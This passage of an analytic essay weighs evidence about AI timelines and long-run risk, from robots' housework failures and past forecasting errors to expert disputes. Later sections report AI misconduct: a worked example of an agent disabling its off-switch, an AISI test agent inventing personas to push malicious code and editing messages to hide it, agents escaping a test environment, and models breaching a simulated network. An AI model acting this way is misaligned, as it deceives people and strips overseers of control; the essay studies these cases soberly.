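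Forecasters draw very different conclusions from METR's finding. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors, less than a year away. METR saw no major shortage of ideas, computation or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, having changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study. Good's argument will look much stronger if the pace doubles again in less time, while Thorstad's will gain support if the pace levels off even as AI does a growing share of the research.

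## How much does a present failure tell us about the future?

People have judged future machines by the failures of present ones since the first electronic computers. Turing (1950) listed things people said a machine would never do, such as learn from experience, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do something really new. He noticed that people seldom supported these claims, and he thought they were generalizing from the machines they had seen. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, each of them ugly, limited to one narrow job and useless for a slightly different one, and concludes that machines have to be like that.

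Turing accepted that people can learn from experience, as a burnt child learns to fear fire, but he thought they had seen too few kinds of machine to generalize from. He compared them to English children, most of whom decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He also pointed out that many of the machines' limits came from their tiny memories, and that engineers were already building computers with far more storage.

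Optimists can also generalise from too few examples. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel prize, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation of why he was wrong. Hospitals did more scans when scans became cheaper, and he had based his idea of the job on one former student who disliked people and did nothing but interpret scans.

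Turing's diagnosis explains why people might be too confident about what machines will never do, but a badly supported belief can still be true. How strong the evidence from a robot's failure with a carpet is depends on how likely that failure would be in each of the futures we are trying to tell apart.

### Weighing the carpet

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If the ratio is close to 1, the evidence hardly matters. If it is far below 1, the evidence counts heavily against the hypothesis.

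Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that someone is 50% confident that machines will surpass people in most intellectual work by 2050, which is odds of 1 to 1. They think home robots are 90% likely to perform poorly in 2026 if this hypothesis is true, because software can improve without better robot hands, and 95% likely to if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives odds of 0.95 to 1, so seeing the robots perform poorly lowers their confidence to about 49%.

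Now suppose they believe that machines must master housework before they can surpass people in intellectual work. If machines were going to surpass people in that work by 2050, decent home robots would probably be appearing already, so they put the chance of poor robots in 2026 at only 50%. The ratio is then 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, and their confidence falls to about 34%.

The evidence is the same in both cases. The difference comes from whether housework is a necessary step, as the embodied view of intelligence implies. Someone who gives that view a 20% chance of being right would put the probability of poor robots at 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 90% = 82% and end up about 46% confident.

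The carpet is even weaker evidence about whether machines will *ever* surpass people. Suppose the same person had divided the other 50% into a 40% chance that it happens after 2050 and a 10% chance that it never happens. Poor robots in 2026 are about equally likely in both cases, because a breakthrough in 2150 would not require good robots now.

| When machines surpass people | Before considering robots | If housework is not a necessary step | If housework is a necessary step |
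|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 50% | 49% | 34% |
| After 2050 | 40% | 41% | 52% |
| Never | 10% | 10% | 13% |

Even if housework is a necessary step, most of the lost probability moves to a later date and very little of it to "never".

The same numbers show how the person should have reacted if the robots had been good. In the first case, good home robots would be 10% likely if the hypothesis is true and 5% likely if it is false, so seeing them would raise the person's confidence in it to 67%. If housework is a necessary step, the figures are 50% and 5%, and confidence would rise to 91%. So anyone who finds a robot's failure very reassuring should be very alarmed if one succeeds.

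It is also easy to count the same evidence several times. A sceptic might list a dozen chores that robots do badly and treat each as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.95, which together would lower confidence from 50% to about 35%. But robots fail at laundry and at dishes for much the same reasons, so someone who knows about the laundry learns little from the dishes. Anyone who has known for years that robots are clumsy has presumably already taken that into account.

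### When a failure is strong evidence

A robot's failure at a task is strong evidence against a forecast if what the forecast describes requires that task. For example, a robot that cares for elderly people at home has to help them out of bed, wash them and get them to the toilet. Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that nobody had solidly demonstrated a robot doing any of these things. That is a very good reason to doubt that such robots will be on sale by 2028, but we can infer little from it about a machine that does mathematics.

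Even then, the evidence can go out of date. Brooks (2017) observed that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. He concluded that AI was a long way from being better than people at writing AI systems. Writing AI systems does require understanding code, so he had good evidence about the machines of 2017 and probably about those of the next few years. But AI systems now finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the obstacle he named lasted less than nine years.

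A long effort without progress is also strong evidence. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no company would deploy a robot that carries parcels from a van to inside the front door before 2028. He declared himself right 18 months early, because more than eight of the ten years had passed without any real visible progress. This is reasonable if progress would be visible. His discussion of quantum computers shows why it might not be. He measured their progress by the largest number that one had factored. A commenter in calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, replied that this measure will hardly move until engineers have learned to correct the machines' errors, however well that work is going. (The commenter also noticed that Brooks had misread his source, which reported factoring numbers up to 35, not numbers 35 bits long.)

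Housework used to fit this description much better than it does now. Robots made little progress at it for decades, but then one completed 11 of Holson's 15 challenges within about three months.

The strongest evidence that a failure will continue is a known mechanism that blocks success. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) mentions the conservation of energy. It rules out every perpetual motion machine, so nobody needs to examine the latest design. But a real mechanism may block less than it seems to. Armstrong and colleagues discuss an argument by Bruce Edmonds that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. The argument still allows a program to outperform every human in every situation that any human will ever encounter, so it does not rule out superintelligence.

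The known obstacles to robot housework are a shortage of recorded movements and a poor sense of touch. Engineers can reduce both, so neither is a fixed limit like a law of physics.

### The first-step fallacy

AI's successes may not tell us much about its future either, and this is a better argument for sceptics than pointing at clumsy robots. In Dreyfus's first-step fallacy, a monkey climbs a tree to get closer to the moon. The monkey could climb the tree whether or not trees reach the moon, so its success has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is not evidence that they do.

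Early machine translation is a good example. In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM had a computer translate more than 60 Russian sentences into English, using six grammar rules and a vocabulary of 250 words. They suggested that machine translation might be solved within three to five years. But a method can easily translate a few chosen sentences and still be hopeless for ordinary Russian, as this one was. Useful general translation took about half a century and a different method.

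One solved problem, however famous, is not enough to show that a machine that proves theorems will soon be able to run a company. Better evidence would be that the same method keeps working as the tasks become harder and more varied. The machine translators of 1954 would have needed new rules for almost every new kind of sentence, whereas modern networks learned to recognise photographs, translate, write programs and prove theorems through broadly similar kinds of training. It would be surprising for one method to work on so many tasks if it were a dead end, although most of them come with either a huge supply of examples or an automatic check on the answer.

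### Forecasts that failed in both directions

Simon Newcomb, one of the most eminent American astronomers of his time, was sceptical of flying machines. He argued that doubling every dimension of an aircraft gives its wings four times the area but makes the whole machine eight times as heavy. In October 1903, Samuel Langley's aircraft fell into the Potomac River on take-off. Two weeks later, Newcomb suggested that people might never solve the problem of flight, but the Wright brothers flew about two months after that.

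Newcomb's rule about size was correct, but he was wrong to think it ruled out a machine that could carry a person. Lift also grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft twice as large in every dimension can stay up by flying about 41% faster. The size limit is far above the weight of a machine with one person on board. Newcomb knew that speed keeps an aeroplane in the air, but he did not see how the pilot could ever stop. People could also learn little about other designs from Langley's crash.

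In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good evidence. Physicists could split atoms by firing protons at them, and each split released energy, but nearly all the protons missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they produced. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon realized that if each split released neutrons that split more atoms, the reaction would keep going without anyone firing more particles. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first nuclear reactor in December 1942.

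Rutherford was right that bombarding atoms with protons was a poor way to produce power, but wrong to conclude that atoms could not be a source of power. The likelihood ratio helps to explain his mistake. The proton experiments would almost certainly have been inefficient whether or not a chain reaction was possible, so although they were strong evidence against that method, they were almost no evidence against getting power from atoms in some other way.

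Writers like to repeat these two stories, which makes them a biased sample. Hardly anyone remembers the experts who correctly dismissed perpetual motion. In the early history of AI, by contrast, the enthusiasts were wrong. The organisers of the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave AI its name, thought that ten researchers could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

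The optimists had seen programs prove theorems in logic and geometry. These successes were likely even if human-level AI was many decades away, because such problems turned out to be among the easier ones for computers. The optimists were wrong about dates but not about what was possible, since computers eventually won at chess and proved important new theorems.

Turing's own forecast fits the same pattern. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play his imitation game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes. Language models reached this level only in the 2020s, more than twenty years late.

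### How good are experts at this?

Armstrong and colleagues tried to find out whose predictions about AI deserve trust. Forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive varied widely and did not converge, and experts' forecasts were not visibly different from anyone else's.

Credentials were a poor guide in individual cases too. Armstrong and colleagues write that, by every reasonable standard, the Dartmouth predictions should have been much more reliable than those of Dreyfus, an outsider to the field. But the Dartmouth predictions were wildly wrong, and Dreyfus's criticism of the AI of his day was prescient. So we can't settle when superintelligence will arrive by appealing to Brooks's standing as a roboticist, or to the standing of those who build language models.

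Armstrong and colleagues recommend asking whether a forecast would survive if history had gone slightly differently. We can apply this check to the carpet. If people had spent centuries recording touch and movement but had written very little down, robots might now fold laundry well while chatbots could barely produce a sentence. Sceptics might then say that a machine that can't write a letter is nothing to worry about. The order in which machines gain abilities depends partly on what data are available, so the lack of one ability is a poor measure of how close machines are to gaining others.

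They also found that explicit models do better than unaided judgement. But a model can still give a bad date. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, and how quickly developers were gaining access to that much. Her report pointed to human-level AI in the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of her assumptions held up well, better than those of her critics, but judges the date to be about twenty years too late, which is itself a forecast.

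### Brooks marks his own work

Few sceptics have made their claims as easy to check as Brooks. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Brooks (2026) concludes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his predictions have held up pretty well, and that he was a little too optimistic overall.

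Brooks correctly predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that someone would already have published papers about it. Large language models became the next big thing in 2023, and the key paper dated from 2017. Brooks admits that he had no idea it would be language models. He also expected that by 2025 companies would deploy a conversational agent that remembers its long-term context, but in January 2026 he wrote that he had been too optimistic and that it still had a way to go.

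Brooks often predicts only that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction is wrong if the event comes early, but not if it comes late. He now calls his predictions about people on Mars wildly optimistic, yet he expects to mark them as "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036. His record is therefore good evidence that robots, cars and rockets seldom arrive sooner than he predicts, but weaker evidence that he knows when they will arrive.

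Some of the scoring is disputed. Brooks has a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases where companies seem to have delivered something but people are quietly helping. He put Waymo's driverless taxis there because remote staff advise the cars in situations they can't handle. A commenter in the Hacker News thread called this "rules lawyering" and cited official figures of about 10,000 miles between disengagements. Another replied that disengagements include only handovers to manual control, not remote advice, and that companies keep the frequency of remote advice secret.

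The same critic had a stronger case about home robots. Brooks had predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home before 2026. When he scored the prediction, he excluded small four-legged robots, partly because they are unsafe around children and can only scramble about. His original wording mentioned neither condition. Defenders fairly answered that charging over clutter is different from finding a way around it, but Brooks could have avoided the argument by defining the test more precisely in 2018. He was more generous in his mid-2026 update, when he allowed taxis with remote helpers to count towards his prediction about driverless services in 50 large cities and still expected the prediction to hold.

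Anyone who scores their own predictions risks misjudging them. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers check the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions. The predictions were surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

Brooks attributes his record to technologies developing at several different speeds. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid demonstration, even software typically takes twenty years or more to spread widely, and reshaping the economy takes over fifty. When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that there was no reason to think so, and that people always believe their own time is different.

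Expecting new technology to take a long time has been a good default, especially for physical machines. But the long delays were mostly the time a technology took to spread. The long-run concern is about what a system can do, and it could be dangerous even when only one company has it.

### The forecasts of the past 18 months

Recent forecasts about software have mostly been wrong in the opposite direction, underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the predictions of several groups, and his own, with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic. Todd suggests that when these leaders predicted something within six months, it was reasonable to expect it within six to eighteen months.

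| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
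| When AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd expected AI to do better on the two tests than most forecasters did, but his guesses were still far too low. One reason he gives is that he thought solving hard problems with known answers might be very different from having new ideas, so he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. Dreyfus recommended this kind of caution, but here it led to the wrong answer, because success on known problems was a step towards solving open ones.

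His other mistake was to assume that low scores meant success was far off. When ability grows steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Three doublings would take robots' best result on the household simulation BEHAVIOR-1K from 12.4% to 99%. Nobody knows how long a doubling would take, and progress normally slows as a score approaches 100%. The last few percent also matter far more for a robot working in a kitchen than for a machine taking a mathematics test.

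These questions don't show that forecasters always underestimate AI. They cover a single period, and nearly all depend on the faster progress that began in 2024, so a forecaster who misjudged that trend would get most of them wrong. None of them is about robots. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on growth or employment by now. Hanania similarly argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted very fast improvement in AI have been right, but that AI has not yet transformed the world as some predicted.

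Forecasters have been too optimistic about driverless cars and the AI of the 1960s, and too pessimistic about recent AI mathematics. This record is a reason for wide error bars around any single predicted date, including Krauss's figure of 120 years for computers to match the brain's efficiency.

### Will there be a warning?

Some people accept that a robot's failure today proves little about 2050, but still expect a clear sign before machines become dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against expecting such a sign in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017).

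He begins with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted. Each student was trying to look calm while checking whether the others were worried.

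Yudkowsky points out that smoke coming under a door is better evidence of fire than a fire alarm, since most alarms are false. People leave when the alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. He claims that AI will have no such alarm, and that experts will never agree in advance that some achievement means human-level AI is near and will still disagree when it happens.

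Yudkowsky adds that important technologies often still seem decades away, even to leading scientists, five years before they appear. A commenter on the essay uses a die to show why this need not be anyone's fault. If you roll a 20-sided die until you get a 1, you should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. This is a good model of a breakthrough that depends on one unpredictable idea, as the chain reaction did, but a poor model of steady progress, where each step brings the goal visibly closer. A reader on the community website MetaFilter (2017) objected that AI's history was the reverse, since people had been saying AI was ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive.

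The prediction that no sign would win general agreement has held up so far. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, people had proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that human-level AI was imminent. Machines have now done all of these, and hardly anyone treated them as the alarm. But many people responded to the evidence without an alarm. Cotra, for example, had brought her own estimate forward to 2040 by 2022.

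The argument becomes dangerous if people use it to dismiss everything a sceptic might point to, which Yudkowsky's reasoning does not justify. If a lack of warning signs is never reassuring, no observation can support the view that superintelligence is far away, and scepticism can no longer be tested. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that we would see no clear sign 80% of the time if human-level AI were five years away and 95% of the time if it were fifty years away. If we initially thought the two equally likely, seeing no clear sign would slightly lower the probability of the shorter time, from 50% to about 46%.

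Brooks made the opposite complaint in 2017. When he questioned whether AI was dangerous, people told him he did not understand how powerful it would be, a reply nobody can refute while the machine's limits are unknown. He compared the situation to showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who could not have guessed that it would need recharging and might have wondered whether it could turn lead into gold.

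The sceptics' position becomes untestable too if they reject each test once a machine has passed it. Someone who is reassured today by a robot's trouble with carpets may point to another chore once robots can handle carpets. One remedy, which another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay proposed, is to ask AI researchers now what they are confident machines will not do within a given number of years. Someone reassured by the trouble with carpets could likewise say now how much more worried they would be if a robot cleaned a cluttered, unfamiliar house by itself in 2030. If they would be no more worried, then the trouble with carpets is not why they are calm.

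## Why do some experts dismiss long-run concerns while others take them seriously?

Many people who are calm about advanced AI have reasons unrelated to the failures of today's robots. The argument intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports that Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Hinton told the BBC that 10% did not seem unreasonable, but that nobody knows how to estimate it.

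A month later Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, told Lehmann (2026) that the fear that machines will rise up and wipe out humanity is "complete and absolute nonsense" (*AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*). Yet he has also argued that we may already have something like AGI, according to Mounk (*Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*). He and Hubinger could therefore agree about what machines can do and still disagree completely about the danger.

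### Too far away to work on

While working for the Chinese search company Baidu, Andrew Ng, who taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google, gave the best-known version of the argument that the danger is too distant to work on. He said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He told Splinter, in *The case against killer robots*, that the problem might be real in hundreds or thousands of years, but that he could not see how to work on it productively now.

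Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, answered in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that preparation takes time. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would suggest waiting 49 years to act. He also thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there, because companies are already spending heavily to build these machines.

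Russell's argument applies even to people who expect superintelligence to be a long way off, as long as they are unsure of the date. Suppose it would take 15 years to learn how to control a superintelligent machine, and there is a 20% chance that someone builds one within 15 years. Anyone who puts off the work until the machine is clearly close accepts at least a 20% chance of finishing too late, even if the most likely date is 2060.

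Ng's point that researchers could not work productively on the problem is harder to answer. An engineer in 1850 could not have written useful rules for air traffic control, even with plenty of time to prepare. When Ng made his comparison, researchers had no system that resembled the one they were worried about, so much of their work was guesswork. They can now study how agents misbehave when carrying out long tasks alone.

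Ng's evidence that human-level AI is far off is also dated. He pointed out that translation programs had been trained on almost every text that existed in both English and Chinese, yet translated far worse than people who had read a tiny fraction of that text. He concluded that human-level AI needed significantly different methods. Machines still need much more text than people do, but they now translate well.

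Today's sceptics about timing generally give much shorter estimates than Ng did. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told CBS News that AI would need years, if not decades, to match people in every area. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that current systems were nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. Neither said the problem was centuries away, and a few decades is not much longer than Russell's preparations might take.

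### Intelligence without ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and it does not determine the goal. People have both traits because evolution rewarded ancestors who competed successfully, but engineers can build intelligence without the wish to dominate. LeCun made the same argument in a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, and Kaplan objects whenever an interviewer describes a program as if it had intentions of its own.

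Most people who hold the long-run concern accept that machines have no inborn ambition, but they argue that seeking power is useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this argument in 2008, and Bostrom later developed it. In Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has no fear of death, but it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because then it couldn't fetch the coffee.

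Suppose a software agent has to finish a report by Friday, and there is a 10% chance that an operator will switch it off on Thursday. If it keeps running, it succeeds 95% of the time. Its chance of success is therefore 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%, if it leaves the switch alone, and 95% if it disables the switch first. A program that compares plans only by their chance of success will disable the switch. It would also get more money or computing power whenever these improved its chances, whatever its goal.

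LeCun answers that nobody would be foolish enough to build such a program without safeguards. Engineers could add a penalty for touching the switch that outweighs the gain of 9.5 percentage points. But the program might then persuade the operator to go home early, or start a copy of itself on another computer, and the engineers would need penalties for those plans too. The dispute is about whether engineers can rule out enough bad plans before a system is capable enough to find the ones they missed. The risk also depends on how closely real AI systems resemble the program in the example. Developers train language models partly to follow instructions and human norms, so these models do not simply choose whichever plan is most likely to succeed.

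Some evidence now comes from real systems. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a difficult hacking challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent went beyond the simulation and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. According to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then invented several people and used their accounts to press a volunteer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

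Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that it did so to complete its task, which Omohundro's argument predicts and Pinker's gives no reason to expect. But the conditions encouraged deception. AISI had switched off misuse filters and allowed internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by the intended route. The agent also misbehaved in runs without this fault. AISI does not know how far the agent believed that the people were real. There were no such incidents in 112 runs.

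Pinker and LeCun are right that intelligence does not bring a wish to rule, but a system can do harm without one. Kaplan himself gives the example of a toy, which has no intentions, choking a child who swallows it. Bishop similarly conceded that machines without understanding could still threaten humanity.

### Does the worry crowd out present harms?

Another objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as fraud, biased decisions and job losses. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in July 2026, warns that terrifying stories could drown out the sober public debate the technology deserves.

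Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. Their experiments, published in 2025, involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Every group remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

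This is good evidence that worrying about one problem does not make ordinary readers worry less about the other. It is weaker evidence about parliaments and research funders, which have a fixed amount of time and money to divide, so a minister who spends a morning on superintelligence has less time for benefit fraud.

AI researchers do not seem distracted by existential risk. When a British survey asked thousands of them what worried them most about AI, only 3% named it, and it was not among the top ten concerns, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Researchers who named another worry may still take existential risk seriously, though people sometimes quote the figure as if 97% dismissed it. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and mass unemployment a 60% chance could reasonably name unemployment.

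Many experts do not fit into either camp. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed a 2023 statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority. But he considers it "very unlikely" that AI will do away with people, and worries more about what people will do once machines have their jobs, as he told Shapira in *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*. Stephen Casper, who is joining Harvard to work on AI policy, is relatively unworried about rogue machines but fears that a few companies will gain too much power. He still supports a pause in AI development, according to Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*. The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to calling AI "superhuman" because machines lack consciousness and empathy. Vallor (2024) also calls for better control of unreliable AI in weapons and critical infrastructure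 in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*.

### Slow spread and ordinary controls

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, give a more detailed reason for calm. They argue that an ability has no effect until organisations use it, and that organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes cost lives. A hospital or a power company will test a system for years before giving it control. This delay leaves time for familiar protections such as audits, limits on what a program may access, and automatic cut-offs. They also think that a system that took instructions so literally that it caused disasters would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with a large one.

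Their argument describes hospitals well but offices less well, because nobody needs a regulator's permission to connect an agent to an inbox. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in 2026 companies and consumers began letting agents answer email, contact suppliers and negotiate contracts, even though the agents were still prone to errors.

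An AI system can also cause trouble before it has spread. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their restricted environment and into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face, while looking for solutions to their test problems. Kaplan told Mounk that headlines about a breakout were false. He said that OpenAI had deliberately disabled the safety controls, that the agents were copies of one program working in parallel, and that the test environment had failed through incompetence and negligence. He may well be right about the cause, but if a leading company can be that careless with its own test, it is hard to be confident that ordinary controls will work elsewhere.

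Controls on the most capable models may not last long either. Developers can put filters on a model that runs on their own computers, but people can download an open-weight model, run it themselves and remove its filters. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, citing AISI, says open-weight models are only four to six months behind the best ones.

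Governments can act quickly, as the United States did on 12 June 2026 when it suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The incidents of 2026 also support Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect, because ordinary precautions limited the damage. A volunteer who read the code stopped AISI's agent, and AISI shut down the test within an hour of an alert from its general security monitoring. But AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on a person being alert.

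### Danger without hands

Robots' failures at housework are less reassuring because a machine doesn't need hands to do harm. Hinton expects AI to be able to cause "complete chaos just by talking to people", and also mentions cyberattacks and the design of new viruses. A program with access to a bank account can pay a courier to move a parcel or a laboratory to make a chemical. AISI's agent tried to get a person to do what it could not do without a body.

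An AI model can be far better at computer work than at physical tasks, as GPT-6.2 Astra shows. In November 2026 it failed to put a single item of laundry into a simulated washing machine. In December AISI reported that it had taken control of a well-protected simulated company network in all 12 attempts, without human help. An attempt typically took about 15 hours and cost $168. An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

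The AI Security Institute (AISI) had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike an earlier test, this one had no planted weakness, so the models had to do original research to find a way in.

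Several of the test conditions helped the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection but no security staff watching it, one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI called this starting position "assumed compromise", as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Real companies have human defenders and larger, messier networks that rely on cloud services.

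The NCSC says the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or avoid a capable security team. But it thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British company networks unaided. It has also reported a marked rise in real attacks using AI since September, although the attackers used known weaknesses, and AI mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In late November an attack disrupted some online services of the British ministry that pays pensions and benefits, but payments continued as normal. The prime minister said that AI appeared to have enabled the attack, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) notes that the investigation had not finished.

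### Does lasting power need factories?

An AI that could break into a network would still be far from ruling the world, because computers need electricity, replacement chips and weatherproof buildings, which people currently provide. Some of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that AI would need strong physical abilities, as well as intellectual ones, to do severe damage. Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host and former investment banker (not Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist), makes an economic version of the argument. He told Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that no single AI can take control of the future because somebody has to pay for every data centre.

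The carpet remark is most useful as evidence that robots are far from replacing people. If a machine depends on people to keep the power stations running, killing those people would soon shut it down. A machine that can plan would therefore have a reason to keep people alive until robots could replace them, and robots that cannot load a dishwasher are nowhere near maintaining a chip factory.

A machine could hold power over people without replacing them. Dictators use money, information and fear to get others to repair their power stations, and software could in principle use all three. A machine could also cause a catastrophe without surviving it. An engineered virus could kill hundreds of millions of people even if the system that designed it stopped running a month later, and AISI's agent gave no sign of planning that far ahead.

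The need for physical industry makes a quick and complete replacement of humanity much less likely, but it doesn't rule out a disaster or a loss of control. It will also become less of an obstacle if robots learn to build and repair machines.

### The asymmetry argument

Some people who think a catastrophe is unlikely still want to prepare for it. They would rather risk wasting some money and effort than risk millions of deaths that preparation could have prevented.

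In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts how likely it was that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 1% chance of this by 2050 if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. With a world population of about 8 billion, such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people. Multiplying by the probability gives an expected loss of at least 8 million lives in the slow case and 40 million in the rapid one.

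Now suppose a $10 billion safety programme lowers the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.99%. It would save 80,000 lives on average, at $125,000 each. American regulators treat a safety measure as worthwhile at up to about $13 million per life saved. By that standard, the programme would be worth its cost even if it reduced the probability by only about one in a million.

The calculation changes greatly if preparation means stopping AI development. The Persuasion article points out that AI might help save humanity, for example by speeding up vaccine development. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year, and a halt delays it by five years. The halt would result in 5 million more deaths, so to be worthwhile it would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.6 percentage points. That is over half of the 1% risk in the slow case, but only an eighth of the 5% risk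 in the rapid one. The asymmetry argument therefore strongly supports cheap precautions on almost any estimate, while the case for a halt depends heavily on how large the risk is and how much of it a halt would remove.

We should be suspicious of an argument that still works when the probability changes by only one in a million. In a story by Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten to bring a weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a huge reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until handing over the wallet looks like a good bet, even if the chance that he is honest is only one in a quadrillion. If we just multiply probabilities by stakes, anyone can justify almost anything by describing a large enough disaster. This objection applies especially to people who count the trillions who might live in future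 centuries, because their stakes are so large that the probability hardly matters.

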